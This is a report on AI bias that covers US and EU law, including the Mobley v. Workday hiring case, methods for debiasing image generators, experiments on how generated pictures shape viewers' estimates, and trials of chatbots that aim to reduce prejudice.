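The FTC's example of steering is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Unintentional errors don't count as steering. In Colorado, the FTC's concern is that a developer who fears liability for unequal results might quietly make its system less accurate. The FTC has the same concern about the 2026 law, because a developer could still share liability for what its customers do.

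The proposal reaches much further than the July 2025 order, which set conditions for what the government buys. The FTC would apply its idea of accuracy to any company that markets AI systems, and perhaps to customers that adapt a model for their own use.

### Mobley v. Workday

US discrimination law can apply to software without new AI statutes. The most closely watched case, Mobley v. Workday, rests mainly on disparate impact, a rule from the 1970s under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it excludes one group more than another.

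Suppose a screening program rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year, and 10% of the men and 30% of the women who apply have such a gap. The program passes 90% of the men and 70% of the women, a ratio of 0.78, which is below the 80% guideline. That doesn't by itself make the program unlawful, because the employer can show that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the women can win if another method would have served the employer as well and excluded fewer of them. The details differ for age and disability, but nobody has to prove a prejudiced motive in any of these cases.

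In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026) reports that Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs also allege that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave and similar patterns that often accompany illnesses such as cancer and asthma.

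Workday has mainly argued that it only supplies software to the employers who do the hiring. In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the task of rejecting or advancing applicants to it. If only employers could be liable, someone rejected by 100 companies would have to sue each one separately, even if the same software had caused every rejection.

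On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss newer claims under California law and the federal ban on disability discrimination. She rejected Workday's argument that California law didn't protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere, according to Reuters, as cited in The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the allegation that Workday designs and runs its screening tools in California connected the claims to the state.

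Lin had ruled earlier that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows that in July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately. The rulings only allow the plaintiffs to try to prove that the software discriminated, and no court has yet found that it did.

In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue, because disparate-impact liability comes from statutes and court decisions that a president can't change.

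### The EU rule on sensitive data

A company can't check whether it rejects Roma applicants more often unless it knows which applicants are Roma. European data protection law normally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore lets providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

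The conditions are narrow. Other data, including invented or anonymised records, must be inadequate for the purpose. The provider must restrict who sees the sensitive data, not pass it on, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why it was needed. The first condition would probably rule out using real people's data to build a correction like Karvonen and Marks's, which needed only invented scenarios. A company might still need such data to check whether the correction worked on its own applicants.

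The article permits collecting the data but doesn't require it, though the same part of the act does require providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. In November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the act, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) counts the political agreement that EU bodies reached in May 2026 to delay the act's implementation among the signs of worry about overregulation that led Colorado to rewrite its own law.

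The Justice Department argues that recalibrating a system to remove a racial disparity is a form of discrimination, whereas the EU treats information about race as dangerous to hold but sometimes necessary for detecting discrimination.

### Can an accurate output be discriminatory?

A disagreement about accuracy underlies the legal dispute. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, the FTC worries that Colorado's law could make a company "suppress a correct result" to avoid an unequal outcome. This worry assumes that the unequal result was correct.

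In the hiring audits, a model's different answers for two candidates often can't both be accurate, because changing only a candidate's name doesn't change their qualifications. Making the two answers equal removes an error. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* similarly argues that the FTC is wrong to think attempts to address bias make a system less accurate. It slightly overstates the FTC's position when it says the agency considers any such attempt deceptive to consumers, since the proposal concerns steering that a company doesn't disclose.

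But some unequal results come from accurate predictions. People with long career gaps might be more likely to leave within a year, and a program that predicts this correctly could still exclude far more women than men. Under disparate-impact law, using an accurate prediction can be unlawful if the employer doesn't need it or has a fairer method that works as well. Someone who thinks employers should be free to use any accurate prediction will object to this rule, but it is half a century old and would apply equally to a manager who made the same prediction without a computer.

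### Is a corrected output false?

It can be. Google's corrected pictures of nineteenth-century senators were less accurate than uncorrected ones would probably have been. In hiring, the output is usually a ranking or a forecast, and the word "false" fits less well. Consider two invented screening programs:

| Program | Forecasts that prove right | Men recommended | Women recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
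| A | 81% | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| B | 80% | 56% | 48% | 0.86 |

A developer who sells B instead of A gives up one percentage point of accuracy for a much smaller gap. None of B's recommendations is a false statement, and both programs are wrong about roughly one applicant in five. But an employer who paid for the most accurate program and received B without being told would have some reason to complain, and the FTC's theory fits that complaint reasonably well.

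It fits less well where no single measure of accuracy exists, as with the personas and stories in earlier tests. An invented engineer, for example, has no true gender. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Developers always choose which data to train on and which answers to reward, so there is no untouched output for a correction to distort.

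Both federal policies also leave room for disclosure. The July 2025 order allows built-in judgments that users can readily see, and the FTC accepts that a clear and persistent notice can change what customers expect. If disclosure cures the problem, the objection is more to secrecy than to falsehood. Steptoe concludes that a company could satisfy both Colorado and the FTC by stating prominently that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy. Few companies would want to advertise a product that way, and Arnold & Porter point out that it's unclear whether a milder notice, such as one mentioning anti-discrimination law, would be enough.

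### Who decides?

xAI argued that Colorado's 2024 act violated free speech by compelling it to alter Grok's output. The digital rights group EFF (2026) makes a very similar objection to the FTC, which it accuses of setting itself up "as an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". Even supporters of overriding state laws have raised free-speech concerns about the proposal, as Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, report. The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading sales claims, which the constitution doesn't protect.

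The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, offers a way to separate the cases by singling out critical decisions in fields where federal and state laws have long forbidden the same discrimination by people. A chatbot's essay on immigration is speech, so a government that demands a more balanced or less "woke" essay is choosing between viewpoints. But a score that decides who gets an interview is part of an employer's conduct, which courts have judged for decades. On this view, much of Colorado's act was easier to defend than the FTC's proposal. The federal purchasing order falls somewhere between, because a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to control what others sell. However, the order's claim of neutrality is harder to accept because it singles out DEI as its example of dogma.

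Whoever decides will need evidence that companies hold. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results in their work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers to report known risks of discrimination to the attorney general. Its replacement does not, so a company that tests for bias and finds it can, in some circumstances, keep the result to itself.

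## Image generators redesigned for balance, and what their pictures do to viewers

A law can require companies to correct bias or discourage them from trying, but engineers still have to work out how to make an image generator produce a balanced set of pictures. They can change the prompt, steer the picture while the model is forming it, or retrain the model. Any such change meant to reduce bias, called debiasing, requires someone to choose a target.

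### Asking for diversity in the prompt

The simplest method is to ask for diversity openly, without the hidden prompt rewriting that some products use. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five image generators and five jobs. One plain prompt was "A CEO in an office". The second version added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes" and asked for a single, realistic person. The team made ten pictures for each combination of model, job and prompt, about 500 in all. Human annotators labelled each person's gender and race, and for race the analysis used only the Asian, Black and White labels.

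The table shows how the results changed when the prompt asked for diversity.

| Model | Women among CEOs | Women among software engineers | White people among CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 10% → 40% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 100% → 60% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 100% → 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 90% → 30% |

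The request changed the pictures a great deal but did not balance them. Grok-2 went from showing no female CEOs to showing no male ones. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian. Across the 25 combinations of model and job, the average share of women rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split stayed at 37 percentage points. Many of the mostly male jobs became mostly female, while most nurses and teachers stayed female. Raza and colleagues call this overcorrection.

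The prompt's wording may explain part of it. The prompt specifies diversity "across the batch", but the researchers' sample code requests one picture at a time, and a model that generates each picture separately has no information about the others. If the most likely picture of a "diverse" CEO is a woman who isn't White, the model may produce such a woman every time.

Ten pictures are too few to judge a modest change, and the team ran no significance tests. But a switch from ten male CEOs to ten female ones can't plausibly be due to chance.

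Asking for "diversity" doesn't really set a target, because the word specifies no proportions. Each model's associations with the word determine the mix, so the same prompt gives different results in different products. The pictures also leave out people the plain prompt would have included. When the prompt asked for diversity, SDXL Turbo's pictures showed no White people in any of the five jobs.

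### Steering the picture as it forms

Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves both the prompt and the trained model alone and works on guidance, the push towards the prompt at each step of generation. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, explain that Fair Diffusion adds a second push, which depends on an instruction from the user. In simplified form:

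new estimate = ordinary guided estimate + f × [s(instruction) − s(no prompt)]

Here s is the model's estimate at one step, the instruction is a short text such as "female person", and f sets the strength of the push. The prompt "firefighter" still supplies the uniform and the fire engine, while the extra term affects who wears the uniform. For an even split, the user can apply "female person" to a random half of the pictures and "male person" to the other half. For 30% women, the user applies "female person" to 30% of the pictures.

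The user therefore chooses an explicit target, and the method needs no new training data. But if f is too small, the firefighter remains a man, and if it is too large, picture quality may drop. Raza and colleagues list lower picture quality and overshooting among the known risks of badly set controls. The user also needs access to the individual generation steps, which open models allow but a typical commercial service doesn't. AlDahoul and colleagues add that the published work on Fair Diffusion covered gender but not race, and that the method isn't fully automatic.

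### Retraining towards a chosen mix

AlDahoul and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) instead. They call the result SDXL-Inc, short for "inclusive", and built it in four steps:

1. They combined six racial groups with two genders to get twelve combinations. For each one, they had ordinary SDXL draw people in 21 jobs, using prompts that named the race, gender and job.
2. They sorted the pictures into twelve training sets and captioned each picture with the job alone, so a picture of an Indian woman became simply "pharmacist".
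3. They trained SDXL further on each set separately. The technique they used, LoRA, trains a small number of added values and leaves the original model unchanged. One of the twelve versions now drew an Indian woman when a prompt named a job, while another drew a Black man.
4. For every new picture, the system picks one version at random, with probabilities that match the target. The researchers gave all twelve the same chance.

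For gender, this worked almost perfectly. In images from ordinary SDXL, women were 5% of doctors and almost none of the firefighters. With SDXL-Inc, women's share was between 48.6% and 52.2% in each of the 32 jobs tested, including 11 that were not in the training sets.

The racial mix was less even. Each group should have made up 16.7% of the pictures, but the face-labelling software classed 5.7% of the doctors as Latino and 27.7% as Middle Eastern. The software was worst at recognising Latino people, so some of that gap may come from wrong labels.

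The same researchers also tried rewriting prompts, using GPT-4 to find those that needed a random race or gender added. This balanced simple portraits without retraining the image generator, and women made up 49–51% of the people in each of the 25 jobs tested. The method avoids the weakness of asking for diversity in general, because the random choice happens outside the generator, which only has to draw the person the prompt describes.

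Retraining did better than another method, ITI-GEN, which learns from reference pictures what to add to a prompt for each group. On five unusual prompts, such as a mechanic with a guitar, SDXL-Inc produced the intended race in 76% of pictures on average and ITI-GEN in 50%. The comparison somewhat favours SDXL-Inc, since AlDahoul and colleagues retrained ITI-GEN themselves and scored both systems with their own classifier.

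Other developers retrain one model to match a target distribution, an approach that Raza and colleagues list as distributional alignment. The model draws a batch of pictures, a classifier labels the people in them, and training penalises the difference between the batch and the target. If a batch of 24 engineers contains 20 men and the target is half, training adjusts the model so that eight of those men would have been women. Unlike a sentence in a prompt, this procedure takes the whole batch into account. But whoever does the training fixes the mix, and changing it means training again, whereas a user of SDXL-Inc only has to change the probabilities.

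SDXL-Inc gives six groups equal shares, which doesn't match the population of any country. AlDahoul and colleagues chose equal shares as perhaps the most intuitive target and stress that the method would work with any other. The random choice also ignores context, so a request for a US senator of the 1800s would need a separate check to avoid repeating Google's mistake.

The method can also lose variety within each group. SDXL generated the training pictures itself, so stereotypes in its pictures of, say, Middle Eastern men can carry over. AlDahoul and colleagues measured how similar SDXL's faces were within each race, on a scale where 1 means identical. Middle Eastern faces were the least varied, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces were the most varied. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards.

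The researchers therefore built a second model, SDXL-Div, by training SDXL on real photographs from Flickr. It lowered the average similarity among Middle Eastern faces to 0.41 and among Latino faces from 0.54 to 0.39. A generator can show every group equally often and still make the people in one group look nearly alike, so balance between groups and variety within them have to be addressed separately.

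### Estimates after six pictures

AlDahoul and colleagues then tested whether the redesigned pictures change what people believe. They recruited US adults online for four experiments and published their plans in advance. Each participant looked at six pictures, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

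| Participants estimated | Ordinary pictures | Redesigned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| White share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups |
| Men's share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with covered heads | Three covered, three uncovered |

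People who saw the redesigned pictures gave less stereotyped estimates on all four questions than people who saw no pictures. The ordinary pictures made estimates more stereotyped on three questions but had no significant effect on the fourth, the share of workers in a job who are White. It made no significant difference whether the researchers told viewers that AI or an artist had made the pictures.

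The ordinary sets for the first question were also more extreme than a user would usually get. About 61% of SDXL's chefs were White, so six chefs drawn at random would all be White only about 5% of the time. That chance is 26% for journalists and 45% for dietitians. The all-male sets were closer to what a user would get. Six random accountants would all be men 56% of the time, and six tailors 97% of the time.

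Participants in the first two experiments could not easily ignore the pictures, because they had to state the race and gender of each person shown. Minutes later, they estimated how many people in that job were White or male. Some may have treated the six pictures as a sample of the workforce, or guessed what the researchers were looking for. Either would change their estimates without changing their existing beliefs.

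Human-made media seem to have similar effects. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) showed 1,800 people fashion magazine covers or film posters. They found evidence that diverse sets reduced biased perceptions of minorities and that uniform sets could reinforce them. This fits the finding that it didn't matter whether viewers thought AI or an artist had made the pictures.

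### Associations that people don't state

In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) used an implicit association test to look for an effect less deliberate than a person's estimate. Their version measured how strongly people link men with brilliance and women with friendliness.

The 1,881 US participants in three studies believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts from a menu, saw four pictures for each, and counted how many looked like real photographs. Twelve of the prompts named jobs, six stereotypically male, such as physicist, and six stereotypically female, such as nurse. SDXL had made all the pictures in advance, so the researchers could control how many showed women. Some participants saw only counter-stereotypes, such as female physicists and male nurses. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books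 and phones.

The table gives the average test scores. A higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance, and zero means no link either way.

| Pictures | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures, test only | – | 0.18 | – |
| All stereotypical | 0.18 | – | – |
| Mostly stereotypical | 0.15 | – | – |
| Half women, half men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
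| All counter-stereotypical | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not raise the score, but counter-stereotypical ones lowered it in Study 1 (d = 0.29 compared with objects). In Study 2, people who saw counter-stereotypical pictures scored significantly lower than people who saw no pictures (d = 0.21), but not significantly lower than people who saw objects. The effect disappeared in Study 3. An even mix of men and women, which redesigns usually aim for, made no significant difference in either study that included it.

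Sim and colleagues report the successes of the first two studies in the abstract but discuss the failure of the third only in the body of the paper. They ran Study 3 in February 2025, soon after the US presidential inauguration, and suggest that people worn out by news about diversity and AI may have been less receptive. A simpler explanation is that the effect is small and Study 1 overstated it. The average effect across the three comparisons with objects is about d = 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so it could be zero.

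The pictures also had no significant effect on whether participants said that men are more likely to be brilliant. In Study 1, the benefit was greater among people who often used image generators, and in Study 2 it was greater among older people, but neither pattern appeared in both studies.

### Who looks like a financial manager?

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that a generator's ordinary pictures increased viewers' bias. They asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the US, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

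In each round of the experiment, the 100 participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. They then looked at either images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion or abstract patterns called fractals, and repeated the task. Choices of White men rose significantly after the AI images but not after the fractals.

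Glickman and Sharot measured something different from Sim and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Glickman and Sharot showed pictures of one job and asked about that job, while Sim's team showed twelve jobs and then tested a broader association between men and brilliance, which pictures of female receptionists may do little to strengthen. Sim's participants already held that association before seeing the pictures, and the team suggests that a short session was too little to strengthen it further. The rise in estimates for male accountants in AlDahoul's experiments also fits the reading that pictures of a job can affect beliefs about who does that job without changing wider ideas about men and women.

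### Choosing pictures and judging faces

A generator's bias can also spread through people whose views it hasn't changed. Image generators often offer several pictures for one prompt, and the user chooses among them. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied this choice in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*. They collected 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and found that the sets contained more stereotypical pictures than non-stereotypical ones. They then ran five experiments with 2,994 US adults.

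The more stereotypical pictures a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one, partly because more were available and partly because of people's existing biases. If three of four pictures of an engineer show men, even someone who chooses at random will pick a picture of a man 75% of the time. Reducing the number of stereotypical pictures on offer led to less biased choices and beliefs.

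Warning people was less effective. Those who knew that AI pictures tend to be stereotyped corrected their choices when the stereotype seemed harmful but not when it seemed harmless. A picture of a male engineer may well seem harmless in a single slide show, but thousands of such choices would add up to the skew that critics of these models object to. This is a reason to change the generator rather than rely on warnings.

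Text can influence people's judgments in a similar way. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people for their first impressions of strangers. Participants chose the traits that best fitted each of 24 faces, then did the same for 24 new faces with advice they believed came from an AI. Earlier raters had scored how strongly each trait was associated with men or women, so the researchers could measure bias as the average score of the traits chosen for men minus the average for women.

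In the first two experiments, with 394 people, the "AI" was a set of highlighted words that the researchers had prepared. Stereotypical advice increased participants' bias, and advice that reversed the stereotypes reversed the bias. In the second experiment, the difference between people's choices for men and women averaged 46% of the difference in the advice when the advice was stereotypical, and 29% when it reversed the stereotypes. The advice that reversed stereotypes had less influence mainly because of male faces. People accepted typically masculine traits for women about as readily as feminine ones, but were less willing to accept feminine traits for men.

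Only the other 388 participants read text written by a generative model. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 three traits per person and had it write a short character description using those exact words. Bias again rose or reversed depending on the traits. GPT-3.5's descriptions conveyed counter-stereotypes more persuasively than the trait words alone had, which suggests that an explanation helps most when advice goes against what people expect.

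All the faces were of young White adults. The advice also stayed on the screen while people chose, so the results show that people follow biased advice, but not that they keep the bias once the advice is gone. People may also follow AI more readily than they follow other people. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed their answer in 33% of cases when an AI disagreed, compared with 11% when another person did.

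### Written replies to stereotypes

ChatGPT can also write counter-stereotypes as replies to social media posts. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) tested such replies on 1,247 people in the US. Everyone read ten short social-media-style exchanges. The control group read only about neutral topics such as hiking. For the other three groups, five of the ten exchanges began with a stereotype about women, such as that they are bad at science. Depending on the group, the reply was noncommittal, a general statement that the trait isn't specific to one gender, or a fact against the stereotype, such as women's share of science degrees.

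Participants then took an implicit association test, which measured how strongly they linked men with careers and women with family. Overall, none of the replies made a significant difference. Readers still rated both kinds of counter-stereotype at 63–64% for effectiveness, so asking people which replies work would have given the wrong answer.

The researchers also divided participants by age and gender. Among people over 35, factual replies were associated with lower bias than in the control group, for both men (p = 0.08) and women (p = 0.03). Among women aged 35 or under, they were associated with higher bias (p = 0.09). The p value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the replies had no effect. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, and only the result for women over 35 meets that standard.

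Even that result is weak. Comparing three groups with the control group under eight ways of dividing participants gives 24 possible tests, and two or three of them would have p-values below 0.1 by chance alone. The evidence that the replies helped older men and harmed younger women therefore justifies another study, but not showing different replies to different readers.

Replying to a stereotype could plausibly still harm some readers, because they see the stereotype before the reply. People who might not have thought about women and science that day first read that women are bad at science. A counter-stereotypical picture avoids this problem because it can show a female physicist without stating the claim it contradicts.

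### Is a changed estimate a changed prejudice?

Most of these experiments measured effects within a single online session of about 15 to 20 minutes. Sim and colleagues retested some of their first participants about ten weeks later, but mention this only in a footnote and draw no conclusions from it. An effect that fades within hours would matter little after one session, but it could matter for people who see generated pictures every day.

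Repetition might also strengthen an effect. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, Glickman and Sharot's AI called too many groups of faces sad. Over 300 rounds, participants' first answers shifted the same way, from 51% sad in the first block to 61% in the last. But they were judging brief, ambiguous displays with little other evidence, unlike someone who has worked with accountants for years and knows who they are. Sim and colleagues also found that people who used image generators more often held more sexist views, but that correlation can't show which came first, or whether something else explains both.

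The artificial settings could have skewed the results in either direction. Participants paid close attention to pictures that most people would scroll past, which probably makes the effects look larger. But they saw only a few pictures once, while a regular user of a biased generator may see thousands, so the effects could be larger in everyday use.

These experiments measured participants' estimates about groups, which fall well short of prejudice. Someone can learn that many Middle Eastern men have no beard and dislike them as much as before, and someone who overestimates the share of men among accountants may still be glad to hire a woman. A wrong estimate can do harm without any hostility, for instance if a teacher doesn't think to suggest accountancy to a girl, but none of these experiments observed how participants treated anyone. The nearest evidence comes from a search-engine experiment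 by Vlasceanu and Amodio, cited by Sim and colleagues, in which people who had seen stereotypical search pictures of a job favoured men more in hiring decisions. A similar test with pictures from an ordinary and a redesigned generator, repeated some weeks later, would be more informative than another set of estimates.

A less stereotyped estimate isn't always more accurate. AlDahoul and colleagues compared viewers' estimates with those of people who had seen no pictures, not with the true figures. Women make up about 20% of US software developers. A generator that shows women as half of developers could encourage girls to consider the job, but it could also lead viewers to think women already hold half of these jobs and so see less need for change.

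When Sim and colleagues asked 525 people what AI pictures of jobs should show, 44% chose the actual proportions of women and men and 32% chose equal numbers. Only 4% chose more women than men as a way to reduce inequality, and 1% chose an exaggerated version of current gaps. The rest said it didn't matter. Women who had just seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures mostly preferred equal numbers, while women who had seen only objects mostly preferred the actual proportions. Men mostly preferred the actual proportions whatever they had seen. The only pictures that lowered implicit bias in any of the three studies were therefore close to what very few people wanted, and a company that let its users vote on a target would probably not choose them.

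## Chatbots built to reduce prejudice

Counter-stereotypical pictures and short written replies to stereotypes had little or no reliable effect on people's unstated associations. Unlike either of these, a chatbot can respond to what a person has just said. Several research teams have therefore tried using language models to talk to people about a group they dislike or distrust, which trained volunteers used to do in person.

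### Deep canvassing, by people and by models

In deep canvassing, a volunteer and a voter have a long, non-judgmental conversation in which they exchange personal stories and the volunteer encourages the voter to see the issue from someone else's perspective. Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes* describes an early study in Miami, where a ten-minute doorstep conversation had a lasting effect on prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different.

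*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) explains why exchanging stories without judgment might work better than argument. Admitting a mistake threatens people's self-image, so they look for reasons to reject an argument. A story is harder to rebut, and people have less need to defend themselves against someone who listens without criticising. In the paper's first experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect on attitudes to unauthorized immigrants. Otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories reduced both prejudice and opposition to policies that help immigrants (d = 0.08), and the effects lasted at least four months.

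An effect that small matters only if it reaches a great many people, but each canvasser needs training and can talk to only one voter at a time. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and in one trial each cost about 15 cents.

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether a language model could do deep canvassing. They randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to either a deep-canvassing conversation with a model about immigration or a control conversation about smartphones. Immediately afterwards, the immigration group was less prejudiced (d = 0.12) and more supportive of pro-immigration policies (d = 0.14) than the control group.

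If prejudice scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.12 means that about 55% of the people who discussed immigration would be less prejudiced than the average person in the control group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The effect on prejudice was still detectable five weeks later, during the 2024 US election season, at 2.56 points on a 100-point scale.

Transcripts showed that attitudes changed most when the model asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the model then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information didn't predict change. This fits Kalla and Broockman's result but is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to hear a story, and people with no experience of immigration may have been easier to persuade anyway.

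### Arguing from the listener's own values

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, combined deep canvassing with moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the listener already holds. In November 2024, they gave 2,877 US adults a questionnaire on five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. About half then discussed transgender rights with GPT-4o in roughly six exchanges.

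The researchers instructed the model to act as an expert persuader, drawing out the person's values, affirming them, avoiding argument, and making a case based on the values the person had rated highest. For example, it told someone who valued purity about religious teachings on human dignity, and someone who valued loyalty about families who had stood by a transgender relative.

People who had talked to the model felt 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale than the control group, who had no conversation. The size of the difference depended on the statistical adjustment. Their willingness to take actions such as signing a petition was 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures the spread of scores). Their agreement with statements supporting transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.13 higher.

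Of the people assigned to the conversation, 12.2% dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who left disliked the message most, the conversation would look more effective than it was. Under worst-case assumptions about them, only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, had the same problem with an agent that sent pre-written messages about transgender people. Their estimates were positive, but the range that allows for uneven dropout includes zero.

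Only 1,155 people answered the transgender-rights survey again a week later. With the fullest statistical adjustment, the effect on willingness to act had fallen from 0.23 to 0.04 and the effect on warmth from 3.9 points to 1.7, and neither was still statistically significant. The effect on agreement with transgender rights was 0.09 both times, but it was no longer significant either because so many people had dropped out. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded, but the evidence for this is much stronger for willingness to act than for views on rights.

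It is also unclear how much the moral reframing contributed. GPT-4o appealed mainly to fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person valued. Its two main themes matched the person's two highest-rated values in 36% of conversations, and neither matched in 16%. A full match was associated with about 4.8 points more warmth immediately afterwards than no match, but the researchers didn't assign matches at random. They also had no group that heard a generic argument.

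### Evidence against antisemitic conspiracy theories

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested a chatbot that argues over facts, which deep canvassing mostly avoids. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 US adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was more likely true than false. One of the theories was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Each participant described the belief and their evidence for it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tried to change their mind, with instructions to make the strongest case it could in simple language and to focus on facts instead of scolding.

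One comparison group discussed working from home with the same model. Another did the same and then read a message saying that an AI had classified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home (d = 0.64) and by 9.3 points more than the chat followed by the warning.

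Believing a theory about Jews is different from disliking them. Across all participants, the conversation had no significant effect on how favourably they viewed Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised favourability by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the debunking conversation's original effect remained about five weeks later. Among people who had the conversation, average belief was 82.3 before it, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. About 80% of that drop had lasted, but the estimate is lower because it accounts for the control group, where belief had also fallen by then without any debunking.

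### Role-play as a refugee

Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, compared several kinds of conversation in three experiments with a total of 1,358 people. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and gave it one of four sets of instructions:

- Correct misconceptions about refugees with facts.
- Interview people about their own values and reasons, without offering new facts.
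- Encourage empathy by asking people to consider refugees' fear, loss and uncertainty.
- Lead people through six scenes as a refugee, such as leaving home or reaching a border, and ask what they think and feel.

A control group chatted with the model about cats and dogs. In the first two experiments, in the UK and Kenya, the researchers measured attitudes before and after the conversation, and calculated

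effect = (after − before, refugee conversation) − (after − before, cats and dogs)

If support rose by 12 points after role-play and by 2 points after the chat about pets, the effect would be 10 points. The subtraction removes changes that come from answering the same questions twice. The table shows the effects in percentage points. "Support" covers compassion, a sense of obligation and willingness to help, while "policy" covers measures such as access to social services.

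| Conversation | Support, UK | Policy, UK | Support, Kenya | Policy, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 1.0 (not significant) | 5.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |
| Empathy | 3.6 | 2.5 (borderline) | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Role-play | 9.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |

Role-play had the largest effect on support in both countries. It was the only conversation that raised support significantly more than facts about refugees presented like a printed flyer. It lasted twelve rounds, compared with six for the other refugee conversations and four for the chat about pets, but it still raised support after the researchers adjusted for time spent.

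None of the conversations significantly changed people's answers to questions about how they perceived refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy refugees were. Those questions come closest to measuring prejudice. People can decide they owe refugees more help without thinking any better of them, so the experiments provide much better evidence of increased support than of reduced prejudice.

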